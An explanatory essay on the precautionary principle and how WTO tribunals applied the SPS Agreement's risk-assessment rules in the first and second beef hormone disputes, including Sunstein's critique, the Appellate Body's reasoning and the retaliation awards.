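# Precaution and scientific proof in the hormone and GMO trade disputes, and what they imply for AI regulation

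## Precaution, risk assessment and how trade panels judge science

The precautionary principle is the idea that a government may act against a serious possible harm before science has established it. Since the 1990s, governments have used it to defend restrictions on beef from cattle raised with growth hormones and on genetically modified (GM) crops. Exporting countries, led by the United States, replied that trade law requires a scientific assessment of the danger, and took the dispute to tribunals. Most of these disputes arose under the treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which set the main rules for trade between countries. Governments have since begun to regulate artificial intelligence systems whose dangers nobody can yet measure well, and opponents of those rules similarly demand proof.

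### Weak and strong precaution

Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) traces the principle to West German environmental policy of the 1970s and reports that versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents. Some versions only permit governments to act under uncertainty, while others come close to requiring them to.

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the UN's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which 172 countries adopted by consensus in 1992. It provides that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." for delaying cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle is modest because it covers only serious or irreversible threats and cost-effective measures, and rules out only one reason for delay. A government could do nothing without breaching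 it, provided it had some reason other than scientific doubt.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle change who has to prove what. The usual example is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998 after a meeting in Wisconsin. It omits the requirement that the threat be serious, calls for governments to take precautions even if some causal links remain unproven, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public". As Sunstein notes, the effect of that burden depends entirely on what the proponent has to show.

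He borrows a finer scale from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, with four steps:

- Uncertainty does not prevent regulation.
- Regulation should include a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- Anyone running an activity that might do substantial harm must use the best available technology, unless they show that it presents no appreciable risk.
- The government prohibits such an activity outright, unless its proponents show the same.

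Rio sits on the lowest step. A ban on a product "until proven safe" sits on the top one.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out its own version of the principle in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (February 2000). The document is guidance without the force of law, and it is closer to Rio than to Wingspread. Officials must first identify a possible harmful effect and then obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. They may invoke precaution only if that evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure they then take should be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen and consistent with how they treat similar dangers. They should weigh the costs and benefits of acting against those of not acting, and revise the measure as evidence comes in. The Commission did not make zero risk a goal,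 and it accepted that the right response may be to pay for research or to do nothing.

The European Commission was bolder in other passages. It wrote that a government should not use a lack of proof of cause and effect, or the lack of a figure for the probability of harm, to justify inaction. A government should also take account of minority scientific views, so long as the scientists who hold them are credible. European law already put the burden of proof on makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives by presuming these products hazardous until their makers showed otherwise. The Commission was willing to extend this to other products case by case, but refused to make it a general rule. It was also an interested party, because the EU had trade disputes to defend. It insisted that precaution as it understood it complied with WTO law, which the exporters denied.

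Sunstein objects to strong precaution, which he defines as a duty to regulate any possible danger to people or the environment that has some minimal scientific plausibility, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that nobody can follow such a rule, because it forbids every course of action, including regulation. The more familiar complaint is that the rule would bankrupt anyone who followed it.

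Some people fear that GM crops will damage ecosystems or health, and no authoritative evidence puts the chance near zero, so strong precaution calls for strict controls. But the controls might keep cheaper or more nutritious food from people who will die without it. Sunstein's example is "golden rice", a variety that might bring large benefits in poor countries. Going without such food is also a possible risk to health, so strong precaution prohibits the same controls it calls for. In other cases, regulation replaces one danger with another. A ban on nuclear power may mean more coal. When the US government considered cutting the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, the estimated cost was over $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives saved each year ranged from five to over a hundred. The head of the responsible agency worried that the expense would close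 local water companies and send people to private wells with more arsenic.

Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle gives no direction, and that many people think it does because they look at only some of the risks. They give more weight to losses from a new technology than to the gains they would miss without it, and vivid dangers distract them from less striking ones.

Weak versions of the principle avoid the objection because they never require a government to regulate, and they leave it free to count the harm its own measure might do. Sunstein accepts them as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty. He finds the Commission's text generally sensible but objects to the precedence it gives health over economic considerations, since a very slight gain in health would not justify an enormous expense. However, the weak versions do not specify how much evidence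 a government needs for a measure of a given severity. Sunstein suggests a scale on which weak evidence supports more research, somewhat stronger evidence supports public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence supports controls. Trade tribunals have had to work out something similar when applying a treaty text.

The law professor Noah Sachs defends strong precaution in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), arguing that Sunstein criticised an extreme definition of it. Under Sachs's own definition, regulation is the presumptive response to a serious threat, even when scientists cannot fully describe it, and whoever creates the risk bears the burden of overcoming that presumption. The legislature decides what the applicant must show, which might be that the benefits exceed the harms but need not be that the risk is zero. Sachs points out that American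 law already works this way for new drugs, pesticides and hazardous waste sites. It also works this way for doctors. Licensing keeps out the untrained but leaves some towns short of physicians, so lives are at stake either way. All fifty states still chose to require a licence, and none found the choice paralysing.

Sachs is persuasive where a statute sets a standard of proof and names an agency to apply it, because the statute then supplies the guidance that the precautionary principle alone lacks. Sunstein's objection still applies where a government invokes precaution without such a standard. Trade disputes also complicate shifting the burden of proof. Under domestic law, a government can require a company to prove its product safe, but if it excludes a foreign company's product for lack of that proof, the exporting country can require the government to justify the exclusion.

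### The questions in the SPS Agreement

The main WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health rules is the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994), in force since 1 January 1995. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health and "phytosanitary" to plants. UNCTAD's *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, a training text from the UN's trade and development body, explains that negotiators had just won freer trade in farm goods and did not want governments to reverse it through health rules. The agreement covers both quarantine against pests and diseases and limits on additives and contaminants in food. A footnote counts residues of veterinary drugs as contaminants. The agreement's definition of a measure includes approval procedures as well as outright bans.

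A tribunal can put the obligations to a government as a series of questions, though it need not take them in order.

A trade panel can first ask whether there is enough evidence. Article 2.1 of the SPS Agreement affirms each country's right to protect life and health. Under Article 2.2, a country may apply a measure only as far as necessary, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". The one exception is Article 5.7, which covers provisional measures. The agreement does not define "sufficient".

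Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to international standards is presumed legal. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) sets these standards for food safety, and other bodies set them for animal and plant health. A country may seek a higher level of protection, but Article 3.3 then requires either a scientific justification or a level of protection that the country has set in accordance with Article 5. A footnote defines scientific justification as an evaluation of the available information "in conformity with the relevant provisions" of the agreement, so the two options require much the same thing. Peel (2004), in *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement*, calls the provision "rather confusing".

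Article 5.1 contains the central requirement, a risk assessment on which the government bases its measure. The assessment must be "appropriate to the circumstances" and must take into account the techniques that the international bodies have developed. Article 5.2 lists what else a government has to consider, including the available scientific evidence, production methods, inspection and testing, and ecological conditions. Annex A to the WTO text then defines risk assessment twice, once for pests and diseases and once for food:

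| | Pests and diseases | Food, drink and animal feed |
|---|---|---|
| What the government evaluates | The "likelihood" that a pest or disease will enter, establish itself or spread | The "potential" for adverse effects on human or animal health |
| Source of the danger | The pest or disease itself | Additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms |
| What else the definition requires | The biological and economic consequences, and attention to the measures the country might apply | Nothing further |

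"Likelihood" suggests a judgement of probability. A country worried about a fruit disease has to consider how probable it is that the disease will arrive on imported fruit and become established, and how much quarantine or treatment would change that. "Potential" ordinarily sets a lower bar, closer to whether the harm can happen at all. The text does not specify how much lower, and the difference affects the cases. Hormone residues in beef fall under the food definition, while a GM crop may raise one concern when it is grown and another when it is eaten.

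Showing that a substance can do harm does not satisfy either definition, because it establishes only a hazard. Risk also depends on who is exposed to the hazard, and to how much of it. Raw kidney beans contain a toxin that causes violent vomiting. Thorough boiling destroys it, so eating tinned beans carries almost no risk, while eating beans half-cooked in a slow cooker carries a considerable one. The European Commission divides a full assessment into four steps. For the beans, hazard identification would establish that they contain the toxin, and hazard characterisation would work out what dose makes people ill and how badly. The appraisal of exposure would estimate how many people eat undercooked beans, and in what quantity. Risk characterisation would combine these findings into an estimate of how often illness will occur and how severe it will be, with the uncertainties stated. The Commission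 conceded that there may be too little information to complete any of these steps. A government that stops after the first two has not established whether anyone is likely to be exposed to a harmful dose.

How much risk to accept is a separate decision. The WTO treaty lets each country set its own "appropriate level of protection", and a country may choose to accept no risk at all. This is the agreement's largest concession to precaution, but two provisions limit how countries can use it.

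Article 5.5 concerns consistency. A country must avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions" between the levels of protection it chooses in different situations, if those distinctions result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Suppose a government tolerates no trace of a bacterium in imported cheese but a good deal of it in locally smoked fish. The contrast alone would not breach Article 5.5, but the government would need a reason for it, and the difference would look suspect if the local fish industry had political influence. Sunstein cites research finding that Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. He doubts that anyone can rank countries as more or less precautionary overall. Few governments could defend all their decisions about risk as consistent, so if Article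 5.5 did not also require discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, almost any health rule would be open to challenge.

Under Article 5.6, a measure may not restrict trade more than the country's chosen level of protection requires. A footnote in the WTO text requires a complaining country to identify another measure that is reasonably available, achieves the same level of protection and is significantly less restrictive to trade. A label or an inspection scheme that allowed more risk than the country accepts would not qualify. A higher level of protection therefore leaves the complaining country with fewer alternatives to cite.

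Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". It may rely on the "available pertinent information", which can include the measures that other countries apply, but it must seek the information it needs for "a more objective assessment of risk" and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". Tribunals divide this into four conditions and require all of them. The European Commission took Article 5.7 as proof that the treaty permits precaution. On its reading, a provisional measure expires when the science matures rather than after a fixed period, though a government may not use a tight budget or other political priorities to excuse a long delay.

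The Commission would allow precaution where scientific information is "insufficient, inconclusive, or uncertain", but Article 5.7 of the treaty uses only the word "insufficient". The Commission did not address this difference. A government may have many competent studies that disagree, so that it has plenty of evidence but is still in doubt, and the wording of Article 5.7 does not plainly cover that situation.

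### How a dispute runs

A WTO dispute begins with up to 60 days of consultations between the two governments. They can also settle at any later point, and the WTO (2017) handbook describes an agreed solution as one of the two main ways a case can end. If the talks fail, the complaining country can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits, to set up a panel. A University of Oslo glossary describes panels as quasi-judicial bodies, normally of three people and exceptionally five, whom the WTO selects for each case. The complaining country must make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence and argument to win if the other side did not answer.

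Panel members are generalists, and few could judge a toxicology study unaided. Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement therefore provides that a panel "should" seek expert advice when a dispute raises scientific issues. The panel chooses the experts in consultation with both governments and may also consult international organisations, but it decides the dispute itself.

The SPS Agreement does not specify a standard of review, which would tell a panel how to use its experts' advice when they doubt a government's risk assessment. The panel could substitute the experts' view for the government's, or it could ask only whether the government's view was reasonable. Peel observes that American and European courts mostly defer to the regulator when the science is uncertain, whereas WTO tribunals, in her account, kept returning to science as the deciding test. She explains this by saying that a domestic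 court can draw on its society's shared values when it judges whether a risk was worth regulating. A trade panel has no shared values to draw on, and science looks neutral. She finds it ironic that questions full of value judgements are then decided by science, whose authority rests on being free of values. Peel was writing in 2004, with only the first decade of disputes to go on.

The panel's report binds the parties once the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Either side may first appeal to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal. Beijing Review's *WTO Dispute Settlement Process* (2013) explains that the members must adopt an appeal report unless they decide by consensus, within 30 days, not to. Adoption is close to automatic because that consensus would have to include the winning party. The timetable allows nine months from the creation of the panel to adoption, or twelve with an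 appeal, according to a flow chart from WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce. Disputes over science have taken much longer. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear any case, so a losing government can now block adoption by appealing.

The measure stays in force after adoption, and the loser gets a reasonable period in which to comply. If the parties disagree about whether it has complied, the question can go back to the original panel. A government that does not comply may offer compensation. If the parties cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask for authority to retaliate, normally with extra duties on the loser's exports. The WKO chart shows a further round of arbitration over the amount of retaliation. The duties can fall on goods unrelated to the dispute. A government that values its ban more than the lost exports can keep the ban and accept the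 duties.

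## The first hormone dispute, 1996 to 1999

The case note *European Communities restrictions on imports of beef treated with hormones* records that the hormone dispute was the first decided under the SPS Agreement. The European Communities, as the EU was then called in the WTO, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six hormones to make them grow faster. The ban applied to European and foreign farmers alike, but it hit the United States and Canada hard because about 70 per cent of their beef came from treated cattle. Both countries complained that no scientific assessment supported the ban. The panel and the Appellate Body both ruled in their favour, although the Appellate Body rejected much of the panel's reasoning.

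### The hormones and the ban

Three of the six hormones occur naturally in cattle and people. Chemists designed the other three to imitate them.

| Hormone | Origin | Action | Codex standard in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestradiol-17β | Natural | Produces female characteristics | No limit considered necessary |
| Progesterone | Natural | Maintains pregnancy | No limit considered necessary |
| Testosterone | Natural | Produces male characteristics | No limit considered necessary |
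| Zeranol | Synthetic | Imitates oestradiol | Limits on daily intake and on residues |
| Trenbolone acetate | Synthetic | Imitates testosterone | Limits on daily intake and on residues |
| Melengestrol acetate (MGA) | Synthetic | Imitates progesterone | None |

American farmers implant the first five as pellets in the animal's ear, which the slaughterhouse discards. They mix MGA into feed.

The WTO panel report on the American complaint, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997), traces the ban to a scandal over a different substance, diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that French veal producers used illegally in the 1970s. Adolescents in Italy reportedly had hormonal irregularities, and people suspected veal. Consumer organisations called for a boycott, sales fell sharply, and in September 1980 Europe's agriculture ministers declared that they favoured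 banning oestrogens in livestock.

The member states disagreed about which hormones to ban. Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom wanted to keep the three natural hormones as growth promoters, and Ireland and the United Kingdom also wanted to keep zeranol and trenbolone. A directive of July 1981 therefore banned hormones in general, including MGA, but left these five to national rules until scientists had examined them. The European Commission asked a group under Professor G.E. Lamming to do this. In 1982 the group reported that the natural hormones would not harm consumers "when used under the appropriate conditions", and that it lacked the data to judge zeranol and trenbolone.

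The Commission therefore proposed in 1984 to allow the natural hormones under controls and to reconsider the synthetic ones later. The European Parliament and the ministers refused. In December 1985 the ministers banned all use of hormones for growth promotion. The European Court of Justice annulled the ban on procedural grounds, and the ministers adopted it again in March 1988. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2012), the EU fully applied the ban to imports in 1989. Veterinarians could still use natural hormones to treat sick animals and to manage breeding, which the directives call "therapeutic" and "zootechnical" use.

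A parliamentary committee defended the ban in the Pimenta Report of March 1989, written after investigators had found widespread illegal hormone use in several member states. The report argued that only a ban would restore consumers' confidence, and said that ten of twelve national veterinary experts thought a total ban easier to enforce. It also argued that the scientists' reassurances assumed strict conditions of use that farmers would not meet in practice, since an untrained person might, for example, inject the wrong dose. This last argument was a serious answer to the Lamming Group, whose conclusion covered only proper use, and it later became the most promising part of the EU's case.

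### What Codex had decided

Codex takes its scientific advice on veterinary drugs from JECFA, a committee of independent experts. To set an acceptable daily intake, JECFA finds the highest dose that has no observable effect in the most suitable animal species and divides it by a safety factor, usually 100.

For zeranol, JECFA used studies of female monkeys without ovaries, which react strongly to oestrogens, and set a limit of 0.5 micrograms a day per kilogram of body weight, or 35 micrograms for a 70 kg person. Someone who ate half a kilogram of meat every day for life would reach the limit only if the meat contained 70 micrograms per kilogram. In properly treated cattle, average residues never exceeded 0.2 micrograms per kilogram in muscle and 10 in liver. Codex then set the legal maximum for muscle at 2 micrograms per kilogram, far below the level JECFA considered safe, because routine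 tests could detect that amount.

The calculation depends on JECFA's premise that zeranol causes tumours only through its hormonal action. If so, a dose too small to have a hormonal effect cannot cause them, but such a dose might still do so if a hormone could also damage DNA directly. JECFA reasoned similarly about the natural hormones and saw no need for a limit on them, adding that laboratories cannot in practice distinguish the hormone a farmer has added from the hormone the animal made.

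Codex normally adopts standards by consensus. In 1991 its members voted on standards for four hormones and did not adopt them. In June 1995 they voted again and adopted standards for five hormones. The SPS Agreement was in force by then, and it gave weight in trade law to standards that were voluntary under Codex. The United States began its WTO complaint in January 1996, and Canada followed.

### Precaution as customary law

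The same three people sat on both panels. After consulting scientists in February 1997, they ruled against the EU that August on three grounds. The EU had not based the ban on a risk assessment, as Article 5.1 requires. Its levels of protection against different substances varied arbitrarily, in breach of Article 5.5. And it had departed from the Codex standards without the justification Article 3 requires. The EU appealed.

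The EU argued on appeal that the precautionary principle was already part of customary international law or, failing that, was a general principle of law. Customary rules bind states because states generally follow them in the belief that they must. If precaution had that status, a tribunal might have to read the treaty's articles on risk assessment in light of it. The EU also argued that precaution applied both when a government assessed a risk and when it decided what to do about it, and that a government could act before scientists around the world all agreed on the "possibility and magnitude" of a danger.

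The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" whose content varied with context, and that even if it were a principle, it could not create a risk assessment where none existed. Canada conceded slightly more, calling it an emerging principle that might one day become law.

The EU expressly told the panel that it was not invoking Article 5.7, the treaty's exception for provisional measures. It was defending a permanent ban, and relying on Article 5.7 would have required it to concede that the evidence was insufficient. It argued instead that it had enough evidence and satisfied the ordinary rules. On appeal, the EU suggested that the Appellate Body consider Article 5.7 if it went on to examine Article 2.2, but the Appellate Body never reached that question.

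In paragraphs 120 to 125 of its 1998 report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)*, the WTO's Appellate Body thought it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide whether precaution was customary law. It held that the SPS Agreement did not include the principle as a ground for excusing measures that break the agreement's other rules, so the principle could not override Articles 5.1 and 5.2.

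The EU did gain some recognition of precaution on appeal. The panel had located precaution in Article 5.7 of the treaty. The Appellate Body also found it in the preamble and in Article 3.3, which recognise a country's right to choose more protection than international standards provide. In paragraph 124, it told panels judging whether evidence is sufficient to bear in mind that responsible governments "commonly act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" where people may die. Precaution could thus lower the amount of evidence a government needs for a grave danger, though the Appellate Body did not say by how much, and the government would still need a risk assessment.

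### Who must prove what, and how closely a panel looks

The panel had ruled that the SPS Agreement places the burden of proof on the government that restricts trade, at least when its measure departs from an international standard. It inferred this partly from Article 3.2, under which a measure that conforms to Codex is presumed legal. The panel reasoned that a government whose measure does not conform must therefore justify it.

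In paragraphs 102 to 109, the Appellate Body called this a non sequitur and reversed it, reasoning that an incentive to follow Codex does not imply a penalty for departing from it. The United States and Canada first had to make a prima facie case under each article they relied on before the EU had to answer. The ruling matters for later defendants, but it did not help the EU, because the Appellate Body reviewed the record and concluded in a footnote that both countries had made a prima facie case under Article 5.1.

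The EU asked for a deferential standard of review, under which panels would accept a government's scientific judgement if it was reasonable. It pointed to a similar rule in the WTO's agreement on anti-dumping duties. The Appellate Body refused to apply that rule to a treaty whose negotiators had not included it (paragraphs 110 to 119). It relied instead on the general rules for disputes, which require every panel to make "an objective assessment of the facts". Under this standard, a panel should neither redo the government's inquiry, which panels are poorly equipped to do, nor defer to it totally.

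Most possible standards lie between those two extremes, so the formula rules out little. The Appellate Body's response to the EU's complaints about the panel's use of evidence shows more clearly what the formula meant in practice. The Appellate Body agreed that the panel had misquoted one of its own scientific advisers (paragraph 138) and misrepresented what several of them said about misuse of hormones (paragraph 144). It let both findings stand because only an error egregious enough to cast doubt on a panel's good faith would count as a failure of objectivity. A government that loses on the science before a panel therefore has little chance of winning on appeal by showing that the panel misunderstood an expert.

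### What counts as a risk assessment

The Appellate Body was more lenient about what a risk assessment must contain. The panel had referred to the "potential or probability" of harm, and in places seemed to require a risk of some minimum size. In paragraphs 184 to 186, the Appellate Body objected that "potential" refers to what is possible, while "probability" implies a higher threshold. The agreement sets no minimum level of risk. Science can never show that a substance will not one day do harm, but that theoretical uncertainty is still not a risk a government can assess under Article 5.1.

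A risk assessment can also go beyond what laboratories can measure and cover the potential for harm "in the real world where people live and work and die" (paragraph 187), including how inspectors and farmers actually behave. A government may rely on an assessment by another country or an international body (paragraph 190). It does not have to show that its officials consulted the assessment when they passed the law (paragraph 189), which mattered to the EU because its directives predated the treaty.

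In paragraphs 193 and 194, the Appellate Body discussed how the measure must relate to the science. The panel had asked whether the conclusions implicit in the ban matched those of the studies. The Appellate Body thought this comparison useful but too narrow. Its own test was whether the assessment "reasonably" supports the measure, so that there is a "rational relationship" between them.

The assessment may set out the opinions of dissenting scientists and does not have to express the majority view. A government may act in good faith on a dissenting opinion if it comes from "qualified and respected sources". The Appellate Body considered this especially likely to be acceptable where the danger is imminent and threatens life. It also described these dissenters as scientists who had "investigated the particular issue at hand", and the EU's evidence fell short on that point.

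### Why the EU still lost

The EU had submitted a good deal of scientific material, but none of the studies that addressed its ban supported it. The studies that pointed to danger were about other questions.

The Lamming Report and JECFA's reports of 1988 and 1989 dealt directly with hormones used to fatten cattle. The panel accepted that these reports met the minimum requirements of a risk assessment. But the reports had concluded that such use was safe, in most cases on condition that farmers followed good veterinary practice, so they did not reasonably support a ban.

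The EU relied mainly on 1987 monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, and on articles and opinions by individual scientists as evidence of danger. The Appellate Body agreed in paragraph 200 that these "do indeed show the existence of a general risk of cancer" from the hormones. But they covered the hormones in general, or whole families of them, and none evaluated the cancer risk from residues in meat when the hormones were used to promote growth. The panel's scientific advisers added that JECFA had taken the IARC data into account and that the two sets of conclusions were compatible. In risk assessment terms, the EU had identified a hazard but had not connected it to the dose that people would receive from eating beef.

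Codex had no standard for MGA, and the panel's advisers knew of no public study of its safety. The EU argued by analogy from progesterone, which MGA imitates, but had no study showing how closely the two resembled each other or what MGA residues in meat would do to people. The United States and Canada had assessed and approved MGA but declined to produce their assessments because the material was confidential. The EU objected that the panel should have demanded them, but the Appellate Body found that a panel had no duty to do so. It noted "an almost complete absence of evidence on MGA" and held in paragraph 201 that the EU had no risk assessment for it. A plea of insufficient evidence under Article 5.7 looked more natural for MGA than for the other five hormones, but the EU had given up that plea.

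The remaining issue was misuse, which the panel had refused to count as part of a risk assessment. It considered the difficulty of making farmers obey rules an economic and social problem that belonged to "risk management". The Appellate Body reversed this in paragraphs 205 and 206, pointing out that the phrase "risk management" does not occur in the SPS Agreement and that Article 5.2 requires governments to consider inspection and testing methods. It reasoned that if the scientists had found the hormones safe when used properly, the hormones "may or may not be 'safe'" when misused.

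The EU had won the legal argument but had almost no evidence to support its case. According to paragraph 207, it had pointed out that the safety findings assumed good practice, but it had not assessed what would happen if practice was bad. The Pimenta committee had heard evidence on the subject, but the EU submitted none of the original evidence to the panel. One paper from a scientific conference that the EU held in 1995 systematically discussed the combination of misuse and weak controls. The paper set out a theoretical framework but did not investigate what was happening on American and Canadian farms or at European borders. The Appellate Body called it, at best, "the beginning of an assessment".

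A real assessment of misuse would have had to estimate how often farmers gave too much hormone or put the implant in the wrong place, what residues resulted, how much of that meat inspectors would miss, and how it would affect the people who ate it. It would probably also have had to address whether misuse would be worse under regulated use than under a ban. The panel found the EU's evidence for this unconvincing, and Europe's own black market in hormones made it hard to assume.

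### Dr Lucier's estimate

One scientist advising the panel, Dr Lucier, did estimate the danger from meat. He told the experts' meeting in February 1997 that of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. He said that perhaps several thousand of those cases were related to oestrogens from outside the body, including those in eggs, meat, plants and fungi, and that one would come from eating meat containing oestrogens that farmers had given animals as growth promoters, "if used as prescribed".

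The panel misread Lucier's estimate as the risk from all the oestrogen in treated meat, when he was speaking only of the small fraction that farmers add. It then dismissed his figure as a mere statistical range, from zero to one in a million, and "not a scientifically identified risk". The Appellate Body corrected the misreading and objected to any suggestion that a risk of one in a million is too small to count. In a footnote, it calculated that if Lucier was right, there could be up to 371 cases of cancer among the 371 million people in the EU in 1995. That figure is too high, since Lucier's rate applied to women, who were about half the population. Counting only women gives about 190 cases, spread over their lifetimes.

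Even 190 cancers would be reason enough for a ban in a country that had chosen to accept no added risk. The Appellate Body nevertheless gave the estimate little weight. It observed in paragraph 198 that Lucier did not claim to have derived the estimate from studies, conducted by him or under his supervision, that focused on hormone residues in the meat of treated cattle. It found his "single divergent opinion" not reasonably sufficient to overturn the contrary conclusions of studies that did focus on those residues.

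This ruling shows that the permission to rely on minority science is of little use without documented research on the question in dispute. Lucier was well qualified, since the panel itself had chosen him as an adviser, and the danger he described was fatal to some of those it affected, but he lacked such research. If he or someone else had published the calculation, with residue levels, the amount of meat people eat and an explicit assumption about how cancer risk changes with dose, the EU could have presented it as a minority assessment. The Appellate Body would then have had to ask whether it reasonably supported the ban.

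### Beef, broccoli and piglets

The United States and Canada came closest to accusing the EU of bad faith in their claim under Article 5.5, the consistency rule. They had to show that the EU's levels of protection differed arbitrarily and that this difference resulted in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

The panel considered it arbitrary for the EU to ban hormone-treated beef while setting no limit on hormones that occur naturally in food. Eggs and broccoli contain more natural hormone than treated beef contains added hormone. The Appellate Body thought the comparison absurd, because consistency would require a government to restrict ordinary foods that people have always eaten (paragraph 221). It also accepted that veterinary treatment differed enough from growth promotion to justify separate rules, because treatment was occasional, recorded and controlled by a veterinarian.

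The EU had more trouble explaining why it treated pig farming differently. It allowed farmers to feed piglets carbadox and olaquindox, two antimicrobial drugs that also promote growth, with no limit on residues. Carbadox was a known carcinogen that damages genes. The EU replied that the drugs were not hormones, had no alternatives, could not easily be abused by farmers and left almost no residue. The panel's advisers contradicted most of this, and the Appellate Body agreed in paragraph 235 that the difference in treatment between these drugs and the hormones was unjustifiable.

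The Appellate Body still reversed the finding of a breach, because the panel had not shown that the difference resulted in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The panel had inferred this largely from the size of the gap between no permitted residues and unlimited ones. It had also noted that Europe had a surplus of beef, which a ban might help to reduce, while its pork producers had no surplus and needed to compete abroad. The Appellate Body was unconvinced by this reasoning and did not believe that the ban's real purpose was to protect European beef producers (paragraphs 240 to 246). The ban bound European cattle farmers as strictly as American ones. The legislative record showed widespread anxiety about cancer, black-market drugs and the quality of meat, and the EU had needed a common rule because its member states' laws differed.

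The Appellate Body thus cleared the EU of disguised protectionism but still found it in breach of Article 5.1, which requires a risk assessment whatever the government's motives. It made no finding on whether the ban lacked "sufficient scientific evidence" under Article 2.2 or restricted trade more than necessary under Article 5.6.

### Too lenient or too strict

Both sides could find support in the ruling. The European Commission welcomed it the day it appeared, pointing out that the Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions. It called the Appellate Body's approach to real-world risk a victory for European consumers.

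The criticism that the ruling was too lenient draws on the exporters' arguments during the appeal. Canada contended that if a government could restrict trade without evidence of an identifiable risk, the duty to assess risks would have no effect. The United States wanted a finding that the EU was maintaining its ban without sufficient scientific evidence, in breach of Article 2.2. The Appellate Body did not make that finding or set a minimum size of risk. Under its ruling, a government may choose to accept no risk, may act on a very small one, and may rely on a minority of scientists to show that it exists. Critics can therefore argue that a determined government need only commission an assessment from scientists who already share its fears. The Appellate Body's treatment of Lucier partly answers this criticism, because it shows that a qualified person's dissenting opinion was not enough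 by itself. But the ruling left unclear how good a specific minority study would have to be to be accepted.

The opposite criticism is that the ruling was too strict, starting with its demand for specific studies. The EU argued that Article 5.1 prescribes no particular kind of assessment and that the line between general and specific studies was arbitrary. The demand also raises a practical difficulty, because if treated beef causes one of every 110,000 breast cancers, no survey of beef eaters could detect it. A regulator who had to wait for direct evidence of that harm could never act. Peel's complaint that trade tribunals kept treating science as the deciding test has some force here.

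But the Appellate Body did not ask for direct evidence of that kind. Regulators routinely estimate risks too small to observe by combining what they know about dose, exposure and effect, and JECFA had done something similar to reach the opposite conclusion. The EU had been legislating on these hormones since 1981 and had the means to commission such an estimate. The requirement seems demanding but fair for the five hormones with published data. The criticism is much stronger for MGA, because the exporting governments had the evidence and would not release it, and the EU lost because it had none of its own.

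### Retaliation

The WTO's members adopted the reports on 13 February 1998 (Lacarte-Muró 1998, *European Communities*). Lacarte-Muró arbitrated on how long the EU should have to comply. The EU had until 13 May 1999, but it kept the ban. Four days after the deadline, the United States asked for permission to retaliate against European exports worth $202 million a year. The EU put the American loss at no more than $53.3 million, and the original panel members arbitrated the dispute.

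Their decision, the WTO's *European Communities* (1999), rests on an estimate of what the United States would have sold if the EU had lifted the ban on time. An EU quota allowed up to 11,500 tonnes of high-quality beef from North America in at a reduced tariff. The arbitrators assumed that exporters would fill the quota, assigned 92 per cent of it to the United States and multiplied that amount by a price of $5,342 a tonne. After deducting the hormone-free beef that Americans would sell even with the ban in place, they arrived at a loss of $32.7 million. The larger part of the claim concerned offal such as tongue, liver and kidneys, which had no quota. The arbitrators started from exports before the ban, adjusted for Europeans' declining taste for offal and for the portion that went into pet food, and put that loss at $84.1 million. They refused to add $20.1 million for sales that American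 marketing campaigns might have generated, because they considered it too speculative.

The US total came to $116.8 million a year. Canada was awarded C$11.3 million (Raghavan, *US beef-hormone damage set at $117 million*), a little under US$8 million at that day's exchange rate. The WTO authorised the American retaliation on 26 July 1999, and the United States imposed duties of 100 per cent on selected European goods (USTR, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*). The list of eligible goods ran from pork and tomatoes to Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard, so the retaliation affected producers who had nothing to do with hormones. The EU accepted the duties rather than lift the ban, and set about obtaining the studies it had lacked.

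## The second hormone dispute, 2003 to 2009

After losing the first case, the EU funded 17 studies of how hormone residues in beef might affect people who eat it. It rewrote its ban in 2003, declared that it now complied with the 1998 ruling, and asked the United States and Canada to drop their retaliatory duties. They refused, and the EU took them to the WTO. A panel found the new evidence inadequate in March 2008. That October the Appellate Body rejected the panel's reasoning, but it did not decide whether the ban was legal. The two sides settled in 2009 with a deal on beef imports.

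### The new evidence

The European Commission gave the work to its Scientific Committee on Veterinary Measures relating to Public Health. The committee published its first opinion on 30 April 1999, two weeks before the EU's deadline for complying with the ruling. It reviewed new reports from a committee of the EU's medicines agency and from a British advisory group in May 2000, and the final results of all 17 studies in April 2002. It left its conclusions unchanged both times. A sceptic could object that the committee reached its conclusions before the research was complete. In a case about Japan's restrictions on imported apples, the Appellate Body warned that governments should not tailor a risk assessment to justify a decision they have already made.

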